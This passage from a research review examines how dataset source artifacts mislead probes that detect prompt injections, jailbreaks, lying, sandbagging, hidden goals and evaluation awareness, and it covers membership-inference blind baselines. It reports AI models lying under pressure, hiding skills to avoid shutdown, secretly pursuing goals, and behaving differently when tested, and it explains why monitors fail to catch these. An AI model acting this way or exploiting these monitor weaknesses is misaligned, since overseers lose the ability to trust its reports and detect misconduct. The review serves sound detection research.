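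Datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious". The deepset collection in Fomin's pool includes prompts that Fomin describes as political bias, which other dataset builders might label benign. A detector whose output differs from those labels has not necessarily relied on an artifact.

Fomin also held out every dataset of one kind of attack at once, instead of a single dataset. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, so training on one list of harmful requests had helped the probe with another, and part of the difficulty with these prompts was unfamiliar content. Accuracy fell only from 70.8 to 69.8 percent on jailbreaks and from 62.3 to 61.6 percent on hidden injections, so other datasets with the same label had been almost no help. We would expect this if the probe mostly learned features specific to each dataset, but the breadth of the labels could also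 explain it. One jailbreak set is multilingual and another relies on role-play, and the injections appear in emails, code, tables and tool outputs.

The choice of language model also affects which held-out attacks a probe catches. When Fomin held out InjecAgent from training, the probe caught 98.9 percent of its attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. The datasets were the same in both cases, so their artifacts and attacks alone cannot explain the difference.

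Kale and Vishwanath's experiment separates the two explanations more clearly because it adds harmless training examples that match the attacks in timing and formatting. These examples removed much of the shortcut. The typical probe trained with them flagged 17 percent of the injection-free moments in familiar applications, compared with 59 percent for the same kind of probe trained without them.

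In applications absent from training, the improved probe flagged only 6 percent of the injection-free moments, but it caught just 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 96 percent in familiar applications. Part of this loss again comes from the threshold, because the probe's scores were lower overall in the new applications. But the probe also separated these attacks from the injection-free moments imperfectly, with an AUC of 0.85. This suggests that unfamiliar tasks and attacks remain difficult even after researchers remove the most obvious artifacts.

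## Detectors of lying and of test awareness

Developers want to know when a language model is lying and when it has noticed that a prompt is a test, since a model that behaves well only during tests would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers train probes to detect both, but they usually have to stage the positive examples, which makes these probes especially vulnerable to source artifacts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that nobody has examples of a highly capable misaligned model, which may be the case that matters most.

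*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trains one lie-detection probe on text that follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-play scenarios. The first kind of probe can still detect the instruction when restricted to the model's answer, because the activations at each token depend on all the text before it. For test-awareness detectors, positive examples often come from benchmarks and negative examples from logs of ordinary conversations.

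### The difference of two averages

The simplest of these probes needs no training loop. Researchers average the activations of each class at some layer and subtract:

*v* = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations).

The result is a direction *v* in activation space. A new text's score is the inner product of its activations with *v*. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests this construction as a deception detector and calls it a "mass-mean probe". Researchers also add such directions to a model's activations to change its behavior, which they call steering.

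To see what *v* contains, suppose that an average activation is the sum of a baseline *m*, a shift *c* if the example has the intended concept, and a shift *u*_A or *u*_B that depends on its source. A share *a* of the positives and a share *b* of the negatives come from source A, and the rest come from source B. Then

mean(positive) = *m* + *c* + *a* *u*_A + (1 − *a*) *u*_B,

mean(negative) = *m* + *b* *u*_A + (1 − *b*) *u*_B,

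and subtracting gives

*v* = *c* + (*a* − *b*)(*u*_A − *u*_B).

The direction is the sum of a concept difference and a source difference. The source difference is zero when source A supplies the same share of both classes, and is included in full when each source supplies only one class. Adding more examples from the same sources only makes the estimate of this sum more precise. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) likewise warns that a difference of means can encode topic, writing style or length if the dataset doesn't balance them.

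A similar split holds even if concept and source do not simply add. Let *p*_s and *n*_s be the shares of positives and negatives from source *s*, and let *m*_s⁺ and *m*_s⁻ be the average activations of its positives and negatives. Then

*v* = Σ_s ½(*p*_s + *n*_s)(*m*_s⁺ − *m*_s⁻) + Σ_s ½(*p*_s − *n*_s)(*m*_s⁺ + *m*_s⁻).

The left sum compares positives and negatives from the same source. The right sum is zero if the two classes have the same mix of sources. If a source has only one class, the data has no average for the other class from that source, so nobody can work out how *v* divides between the two sums without collecting new examples.

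The formula also predicts how such a probe will fail. Suppose two single-class sources have a concept difference of length *C* and a perpendicular source difference of length *D*. With the threshold halfway between the class averages, a typical negative example in the positives' format scores (*D*² − *C*²)/2 above the threshold, and a typical positive example in the negatives' format scores the same amount below it. If *D* is larger than *C*, the probe misclassifies both, even though it classifies typical training examples correctly.

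### Separating the test from its format

In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that linear probes on a Llama model could separate real test prompts from ordinary ones, and suggested that the model internally represents the difference. But test prompts also tend to look like tests, with lettered options or the standard form of a word problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's source from its format with a crossed design, in which both test prompts and ordinary prompts could have a benchmark or casual format.

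The benchmark-format test prompts came from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual prompts from ordinary use were the opening messages of ShareGPT conversations, which Devbunova sampled to match the benchmark prompts in length. The benchmark-format prompts from ordinary use were suitable ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions. The casual test prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

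Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual ordinary prompts, while the paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows how often each probe labeled a prompt as a test.

| Probe | Test, benchmark format (%) | Test, casual format (%) | Ordinary use, casual format (%) | Ordinary use, benchmark format (%) |
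|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's labels matched the format almost perfectly, as the formula predicts when the source difference dominates. Writing style had little effect. When Devbunova had the ShareGPT messages rewritten in an academic tone but left them in free form, the probe labeled almost none of them as tests.

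The paired probe could have succeeded by recognizing ShareGPT's content in either format, because all the ordinary prompts began as ShareGPT messages and none of the test prompts did. Its test examples came from the same four cells as its training examples, so they would not reveal this. Devbunova instead takes the success as a sign that the probe learned the context once format no longer predicted the label. The first line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model, so the MuTual lines are a weak stand-in for casual tests, and the standard probe's 0 percent on them isn't clearly a mistake.

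The results on safety benchmarks add to the doubt. Both probes labeled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although researchers use both as tests. The 2025 study's probes, by contrast, classified current safety evaluations as tests. The disagreement may come from the studies' use of different Llama models, but we would also expect it if each probe had learned to recognize its own training sources.

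Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show that the problem can return during testing. They built their direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then tested how well it separated real conversations in WildChat from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The best layer had an AUC above 0.7 in all six models, but these two classes again differ in source. Their steering experiments are better evidence that the direction is related to testing. Pushing activations toward the evaluator side made three of the four steered models more likely to mention being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increase was about 0.7 points for the smaller of two Olmo 3 models and 0.2 for the larger.

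### Different wordings, different directions

Even when both classes contain identical tasks, researchers must choose the words that signal a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and applied them all to the same task text. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 difference-of-means directions for each of ten models.

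Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. The similarity averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, for directions built with different pairs of framings. Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the variance in the directions to a part that all the framings share, 39.9 percent to the test framing and 31.5 percent to the ordinary-use framing.

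These shares imply a similarity of only about 0.27 between two directions with no framing in common. By the same arithmetic, averaging all 36 directions would raise the shared part to about 70 percent. Even the shared part may not represent test awareness, since several test framings may use similar vocabulary.

The choice of framing also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of tests. Like other researchers, Noël scored each model by how far the direction's AUC was above or below 0.5 at the best layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on which of three ordinary-use framings was paired with the same test framing. Four models are few for a correlation, but results on two other model families also ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the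 score rises with model size, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reported the opposite. Noël could reproduce either sign by changing only the framings.

The standard test set also draws its two kinds of prompts from different sources. Its test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its ordinary prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. That classifier was trained on the test set's labels and the probes were not, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a probe could score well by detecting only differences in wording. Noël also built directions after randomly swapping the labels within each training pair, which removes the labels' meaning. These directions still reached between 70 and 116 percent of the second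 study's published scores for four models, partly because picking the best of many layers inflates any score.

These findings show that a score from one pair of framings is weak evidence of how models compare. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need about nine pairs, even under generous assumptions. The findings don't rule out that models can recognize tests.

Lie detection is similarly sensitive to wording. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in deception probes' performance. They interpret this differently, as a sign that there are several kinds of deception and each instruction pair captures one. If so, part of what looks like a source difference in *v* would belong to the concept.

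### The refusal direction and matched pairs

Researchers use the same subtraction to find the direction in a model's activations that governs refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) follows the standard recipe, taking 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench and three similar collections and 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca, so the two averages differ in source as well as harmfulness. When Noël analysed a standard split of this kind, word counts separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993, and prompt length alone reached 0.799.

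In this recipe, researchers compute one candidate direction per layer and test each on the model's behavior, a safeguard that most detection probes lack. Removing the chosen direction must make the model refuse fewer harmful prompts, and adding it must make the model refuse more harmless ones. A direction that only marked Alpaca's style would probably fail this test. But a direction can pass because of its concept component and still have a large source component, which would cause errors if someone used the direction to detect harmful prompts.

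Other researchers build pairs in which each harmful prompt has a similar harmless partner. If the activations add up as in the formula, whatever the partners share cancels in the subtraction. The methods differ in what they hold fixed:

- *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) uses AdvBench prompts and harmless versions in which a language model replaced as few keywords as possible.
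- *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the frame of the harmful request, such as "Write a tutorial on how to", and inserts an action and object from an ordinary instruction dataset.
- *The Safety Operator* (2026) keeps the subject area and main nouns but changes the purpose to something safe, educational or creative.

Keeping the same frame in both prompts of a pair removes the contrast between questions and commands that may have confounded the harmful-prompt probes described earlier, but the topic can still differ. Keeping the same topic leaves the frame free to differ. Keyword replacement can also introduce a new source artifact, because a language model edits only the harmless half of each pair. In *The Safety Operator*, Claude wrote both halves of the 200 new pairs. That study also excluded harmless prompts with protective wording, such as requests to explain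 how to prevent a crime, because models recognize them too easily.

Training examples for test awareness can also be matched. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes both classes from one model's reasoning on the same eight benchmarks. The positives are sentences in which the model first remarks that it is being tested, and the negatives are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning without such remarks. This removes the contrast between benchmarks and chat logs, but a probe could still learn the wording of the remarks and miss awareness that the model doesn't verbalize.

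### What lie detectors learn from staged lies

The clearest case of a lie detector learning the source of its examples involves detectors that use text instead of activations. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested whether classifiers built on text embeddings could detect *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance. The classifiers caught 89 percent of cases when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models, but only 2 percent when both came from the same model. They could also tell one model's honest answers from another's.

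Probes on activations can instead learn to detect the instruction to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) perfectly predicts the label in several earlier training sets. They tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character's prompt. In the second, true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

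A third test made the model choose between telling the truth and following instructions. It had to answer a simple question in a given format, but only the false answer fit the format. The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and one the researchers designed.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
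| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The same kind of orders, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

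Both probes trained on explicit orders fell below chance when both answers had the same character prompt. The probes in the fourth and fifth rows, whose training prompts did not reveal the label, hardly changed. This is consistent with the failing probes having learned the prompt. But under the shared prompt, the true answer is less obedient and less likely than the false one, which could also explain the drop.

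The obedience test shows that matching the prompts is not enough. The probe in the fifth row was trained on pairs with identical prompts, yet it ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths almost every time. Honest answers in its training data presumably also complied with what models normally learn to do. Von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by adding yes-or-no questions with an order to answer wrongly, which made the true answer disobedient. Their probe's perfect score on the obedience test follows from that design, but its score of 0.976 on the characters depends less on it.

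These tests depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this standard, whether or not it relies on a source artifact.

Another way to remove the staging is to hide it from the probe. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, filtered out the tokens that give the behavior away, such as system prompts and written reasoning. The AUC of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

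Text that reveals a behavior is only sometimes a source artifact. A system prompt that orders the model to fail is there only because researchers staged the failure, but a model's own written plan to fail is good evidence that a monitor should use. The filtering removes both, so the results show how much these probes depend on explicit text. Only part of that dependence comes from how researchers built the classes.

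Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop with lies that models were trained to tell. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' reasoning to confirm that they held the belief they denied. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies (guessing gives 0.5).

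### Lies a model produces by itself

If detectors fail because somebody else wrote or dictated the lies in their training data, they should work better when trained on lies that the monitored model produces by itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), published by Anthropic. They built 12 settings that tempt a model to lie, such as playing a company's spokesperson, hiding its skill at chess to avoid a shutdown, or agreeing with a mistaken user. They first asked most questions neutrally to learn what the model believed, then applied pressure and looked for a contradiction. This produced about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families.

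The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to answer whether they had lied. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without any training. Training on more types of lie didn't help. Detectors transferred mainly between settings that looked alike, for example from denying the ability to draw with text characters to hiding skill at chess.

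Having the same model write every answer therefore did not produce a general lie detector. One reason may be that the circumstances still differed between honest and deceptive examples, and a detector can learn those differences. In the chess example that Hopkins and colleagues print, only the lying model's prompt includes a threat to delete the model. In another, a star marks an answer option only in the deceptive case.

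The study doesn't show whether self-generated lies are better or worse than outside ones for training detectors, because it reports no detector trained on outside lies alone. Its labels are also uncertain. A GPT-5 judge changed about a quarter of them, and some of the remaining "lies" may be confusion or role-play. The detectors were fine-tuned models, so probes on activations might behave differently.

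*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from data that was almost entirely off-policy. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenario, split equally between falsehoods and honest statements. Most add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. The dataset includes all four combinations of honest and deceptive first answers and replies, so a dishonest first answer doesn't reveal whether the reply is a lie. Where models had produced lies by themselves, the researchers added off-policy examples so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship to identify lies. They also controlled for length and number of messages.

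The best probes scored an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second goal, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor given only the agent's actions. The agents' system prompts told them to pursue the second goal, and the activations that the probes read could carry traces of that instruction, which the monitors were not given. However, the negative examples included earlier steps by the same agents, before they acted on the goal, so detecting the instruction alone would not have separated the positive examples from all the negative ones.

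A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had trained two models to have hidden goals, and both gave the same denial of one particular goal, which was a lie from one model and true from the other. The best type of probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUC of 0.995. The transcripts had the same structure, and the probe had not trained on these two models, so it could not have learned which model tends to lie.

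The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for their opposite results. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more training examples and estimate that fewer than 1 percent of their labels are wrong. They also trained probes on fixed activations instead of changing the model. Still, their success shows that training examples needn't come from the monitored model if the dataset is designed so that an example's source doesn't predict its label.

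### Changing only the source of a wrong answer

In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li ran a more controlled comparison, though it concerned training a model to be honest rather than detecting lies. They used self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short dialogues. In each dialogue, the model answers a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then either admits the error or confirms that it told the truth. The original method takes the wrong answers from outside the model. The researchers suspected that the model's own mistakes would work better and do less damage.

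They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each multiple-choice question and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The off-policy version used a wrong option that GPT-4.1 never chose, and the on-policy version used GPT-4.1's own wrong answers. Both versions had the same questions and dialogue format.

The off-policy version made the model more honest in new situations. In one test, a system prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The off-policy model's rate of confessing to wrong answers was 48 points higher than its rate of confessing to right ones. The gap was 5 points for the on-policy model, about the same as before training. The off-policy model was also much more likely to reveal a hidden goal when it acted as a tutor with secret instructions.

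But the off-policy version made the model less reliable. The model then gave wrong answers to 48 percent of a set of factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, compared with 11 percent for the on-policy version. GPT-4.1 itself missed 9 percent when asked again, presumably because its answers vary between attempts. The model probably became less reliable because the training dialogues teach it to give the wrong answers as well as to confess them.

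A source cue may explain the better transfer. The model would never have given the wrong answers in the off-policy data, but it often gives the right ones. It can therefore fit the data by confessing to any answer it would not have given, which is close to the definition of a lie. The on-policy data lacks this cue because the model produces both the right and the wrong answers, and it often can't tell which of its answers are mistakes.

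Follow-up tests give this explanation little support. If belief were what mattered, mistakes the model rarely makes should have worked better in training than mistakes it makes often. Chaurasia and colleagues compared wrong answers the model gave 13 percent of the time with ones it gave 65 percent of the time, and found almost no difference on the hidden-goal test. Both versions did much worse than the off-policy one. Every outside answer in the experiment was also one the model never gave, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of belief. The results also come from one model and mostly from one training run per version.

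## Checking a dataset before training

Before training a model, builders can check whether the positive and negative examples come from different sources. The quickest check takes minutes, and the most demanding one has to be planned before anyone labels an example.

| Audit | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Label-by-source table | Each example's label and source | How well the source alone predicts the label |
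| Source classifier within each label | Examples, labels and sources | Whether examples with the same label reveal their source |
| Blind baseline | Labels and a deliberately incomplete version of each example | How well the incomplete version predicts the label |
| Automatic description | Pairs of answers, usually with labels | Short phrases for how the answers differ |
| Recorded derivation | The intermediate judgments behind each label | A label that anyone can recompute and dispute |

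These audits can show that a shortcut is available. Whether a model learns it only becomes clear after training.

### Counting labels by source

Suppose a builder has collected 10,000 prompts from four sources to train a harmful-prompt detector. The table shows the label counts and how many labels the builder could guess correctly from the source alone.

| Source | Harmful | Benign | Best guess | Correct guesses |
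|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0 | Harmful | 3,000 |
| B | 0 | 4,000 | Benign | 4,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either | 1,000 |
| D | 500 | 500 | Either | 500 |
| All | 4,500 | 5,500 | | 8,500 |

Source alone predicts 85 percent of the labels, compared with 55 percent for always answering "benign". Ranking the examples by source gives an AUC of 0.95.

The same table shows how much information the source carries. If a share *h* of a group is harmful, the uncertainty about a label in that group, in bits, is

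*H*(*h*) = −*h* log₂ *h* − (1 − *h*) log₂(1 − *h*).

The label entropy *H* is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all the labels agree. For the whole dataset, *H*(0.45) is 0.99 bits. Knowing the source removes all uncertainty about the labels of the 7,000 prompts from A and B but none about those of the 3,000 from C and D, which leaves an average of 0.30 bits. The source therefore provides about 0.69 of the 0.99 bits.

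When one class is rare, measuring how well the source predicts the label in bits is more informative than measuring it by accuracy. If 100 positives come from one source and 9,900 negatives from another, always guessing "negative" is already 99 percent accurate. Knowing the source raises accuracy by only one percentage point, even though it provides all the information about the label.

A high figure means that a shortcut is available if the prompts reveal their source, which you can't tell from the counts. A low figure is reassuring only if the list of sources is detailed enough. Source C looks balanced, for example, but it may combine a file of harmful prompts with a file of benign ones. If so, listing the two files separately would raise the accuracy of guessing from 85 to 95 percent and the information from 0.69 to 0.89 bits.

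The table also helps interpret later test results. A detector that is perfect on A and B but 75 percent accurate on C and D scores 92.5 percent overall. The 75 percent is the better estimate of what it has learned about harm, because knowing an example's source does not help it classify C and D.

For preference pairs, the equivalent table counts how often each generator's answer was chosen and how often it was rejected. Repeating the count within each subject or language can reveal opposite asymmetries that cancel out in the total.

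### Classifying sources within one label

A source classifier tests whether the examples reveal where they came from. Training one on all 10,000 prompts would give an ambiguous result. A contains only harmful prompts and B only benign ones, so the classifier could tell the two sources apart by recognizing harm. Fomin's source classifier has the same ambiguity because its pool includes many single-class datasets.

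Comparing prompts that have the same label removes most of this ambiguity. The builder trains one classifier to separate A's harmful prompts from those of C and D, and another to separate B's benign prompts from those of C and D. If both sides of each comparison are the same size, random guessing will be right 50 percent of the time. The builder doesn't need to tell C from D, because both are half harmful.

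If the two classifiers score 98 and 55 percent, A's prompts have a distinctive feature that a detector could use as a sign of harm, while B's look much like other benign prompts. To find the feature, the builder can remove the formatting or shuffle the words, then retrain the classifier, as Sun and colleagues did with chat models' answers.

A high score does not prove that the mark is a source artifact, because examples with the same label can still differ in content. If A's harmful prompts are about weapons and C's are about fraud, the classifier can tell them apart by topic. Comparing prompts of similar topic and severity makes the result easier to interpret.

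Some data allow a cleaner comparison, between examples that have the same label but come from different sources. The text-based lie detectors described earlier distinguished one model's honest answers from another's. Since both sets of answers were honest, dishonesty could not explain the detectors' success.

A score near 50 percent shows only that this classifier found no mark in this amount of data. A different classifier might find one, and a mark that appears on only a few examples can leave the average score almost unchanged.

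The test requires two sources that share a label, so it is impossible when each label has only one source, as with the red-team prompts and office email described earlier. The builder would first have to collect some harmful emails or some harmless prompts in the red-team style.

### Predicting the label without the essential information

A blind baseline is a predictor that lacks the information the task requires. Builders can use it even when they don't know where the examples came from. Several versions take little compute to train, but each can succeed for a legitimate reason.

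| What the predictor receives | Where it applies | A legitimate reason for success |
|---|---|---|
| The answer without its prompt | Preference pairs, labeled answers | Some faults are visible in the answer itself |
| The prompt without its answer | Labels on single answers | Models handle some kinds of prompt badly |
| Word counts | Any text | Some words are evidence of the concept |
| Length | Any text | A good answer may need more detail |
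| Metadata, such as dates or generator names | Any data with such records | Some sources are better than others |

The prompt alone can't predict which of two answers people preferred, because both answers share it. Predicting labels from the prompt alone is more useful for guard-model data, where it shows how much an answer's label depends on the request. Metadata can also be very predictive. For example, the names of the video generators strongly predicted which videos people chose.

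The practice comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several research groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone and did far better than guessing. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit an assigned relation, and those asked for a contradiction often used negative words such as "nobody". A hypothesis alone should not determine how it relates to an unseen premise, so the result showed that the data contained a shortcut.

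To interpret a blind score, a builder needs to know what score a fair dataset would give. In a balanced natural language inference dataset, a predictor that can't see the premise should do little better than guessing. Preference data is different because a predictor that can't see the prompt can still detect incoherent answers, so it should beat guessing. A high score on preference data is a reason to check what the predictor relied on.

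### How blind predictors beat membership-inference attacks

*Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether a model's training data included a particular text. People want to use it to detect training on copyrighted work, for example. The positive examples, called members, are texts the model was trained on, and the negatives are texts it wasn't trained on. Methods for this task, called attacks, typically rely on the probability the model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for training data.

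In membership inference, a blind baseline predicts membership without querying the model, so it can do no better than chance if members and non-members come from a random split of one collection. But developers rarely release such a split for large models, so researchers assembled non-members after the fact. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onward as non-members.

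*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warned that collecting non-members can introduce unintended differences between them and the members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured the problem on eight datasets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Without using the model, their predictors relied on dates in the text, word counts or rare strings more common among members. The table compares these predictors with the best published attack on each dataset. Some rows give the AUC, and others give the share of members correctly identified when 1 or 5 percent of non-members are wrongly flagged as members.

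| Dataset | Difference between members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017, 2023 onward | Caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Known training books, books from 2023 onward | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Before March 2020, after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Before July 2020, August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
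| ArXiv, all against one month | Before March 2023, March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| ArXiv, adjacent months | February 2023, March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English captions, captions translated into English | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Added to the site before and after February 2019 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

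Some of the cues were very simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 caught 52.3 percent of members, more than the best attack did. In the arXiv set that compares all earlier papers with those from one month, the predictor labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which caught 10.6 percent of members with no false alarms.

The Project Gutenberg case shows that two classes matched on one property can still differ in another. The builders had restricted both classes to books published between 1850 and 1910, but the site had changed the preface it adds to each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Using only the books' own text, the predictor still identified 16.6 percent of members at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

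LAION-MI is a set of image captions selected so that a classifier trained to separate members from non-members did badly on average. Das and colleagues still found that 0.30 percent of member captions contained a special non-breaking space, while no non-member caption did, because the translation model that produced the non-member captions could not generate this character. Marks this rare barely affect an average, but together they identified 8.9 percent of members with few false alarms.

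Three of the eight margins are less than one percentage point, so the blind predictors only matched the attacks there. The blind predictors also learned from labeled members and non-members, which many attacks don't use, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild some of the datasets from published descriptions. But even a tie undermines an attack's result, because a score that can be achieved without the model is not evidence about the model's training data.

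Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) also found this problem in *SoK*, a review of the field. They trained word-count classifiers on six datasets that more than ten papers had used, and the classifiers often had higher AUCs than the attacks.

A successful blind baseline doesn't show that an attack used the same cues. Maini and Suri tested this in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They took an attack whose paper had won an award at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and ran it on older and newer Wikipedia text. The three target models had trained on neither, so the AUC should have been 0.5, but it was between 0.64 and 0.69. On members and non-members from a matched split, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.60, so the attack was responding at least partly to the age of the text.

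### How researchers adopted the check

By 2026, new benchmarks routinely reported blind baselines. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one shuffled stream of training data, taking members from before a saved checkpoint of the model and non-members from after it. Four blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. No published attack did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the highest AUC was 0.513.

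The same paper explains how cleaning only one class creates an artifact. If both copies of a rare document are in the training data, the builder removes one as a duplicate. If both are in the held-out data, both remain, because the builder compares that data only with the training set. The classes then differ even though the original split was random. In one earlier benchmark with this kind of cleaning, a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some parts.

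*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on dates and text quality. A word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the best attacks reached 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the classes, the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. The classifier's result is weaker evidence of a good match in the smaller domains, because one has only 113 texts per class, which gives a classifier little to learn from.

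A blind baseline can also correct for differences between the classes. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether a model had trained on a particular data table. To get a blind baseline, they ran the same procedure on a second model that had trained on none of the tables. For one target model, the AUC was 0.99 and the blind AUC was 0.69, so differences between the tables explained only part of the result. For another, the AUC was 0.54 and the blind AUC was 0.56, which is no evidence of membership.

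Researchers still use some datasets with known problems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) kept WikiMIA, even though its member and non-member texts are known to come from different periods, because few other benchmarks work for closed models.

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same dataset. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences in most of the text and image benchmarks it tested but called LAION-MI mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had earlier separated part of LAION-MI by looking for rare characters in the captions. A passing result therefore applies only to the features and measure the auditor chose.

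### Describing how chosen and rejected answers differ

Blind baselines test cues that somebody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for unexpected ones with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Fomin used to split activations into features. The method has four steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
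2. Train the autoencoder to rewrite each difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Have a language model describe each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. Keep the description only if it also predicts the feature's value on other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

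On LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning, so dislike of the topic is probably not the main reason. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but a reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize it on all prompts.

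The first three steps don't use the labels, so a builder can run them before paying annotators. These steps show how the method of generating answers limits what the labels can measure. In a dataset called PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model instructed to express diverse values wrote all the answers, which differed more in content. A builder could look for source artifacts by using the same features to predict which model wrote an answer. Features that predict both the model and the label are worth examining further.

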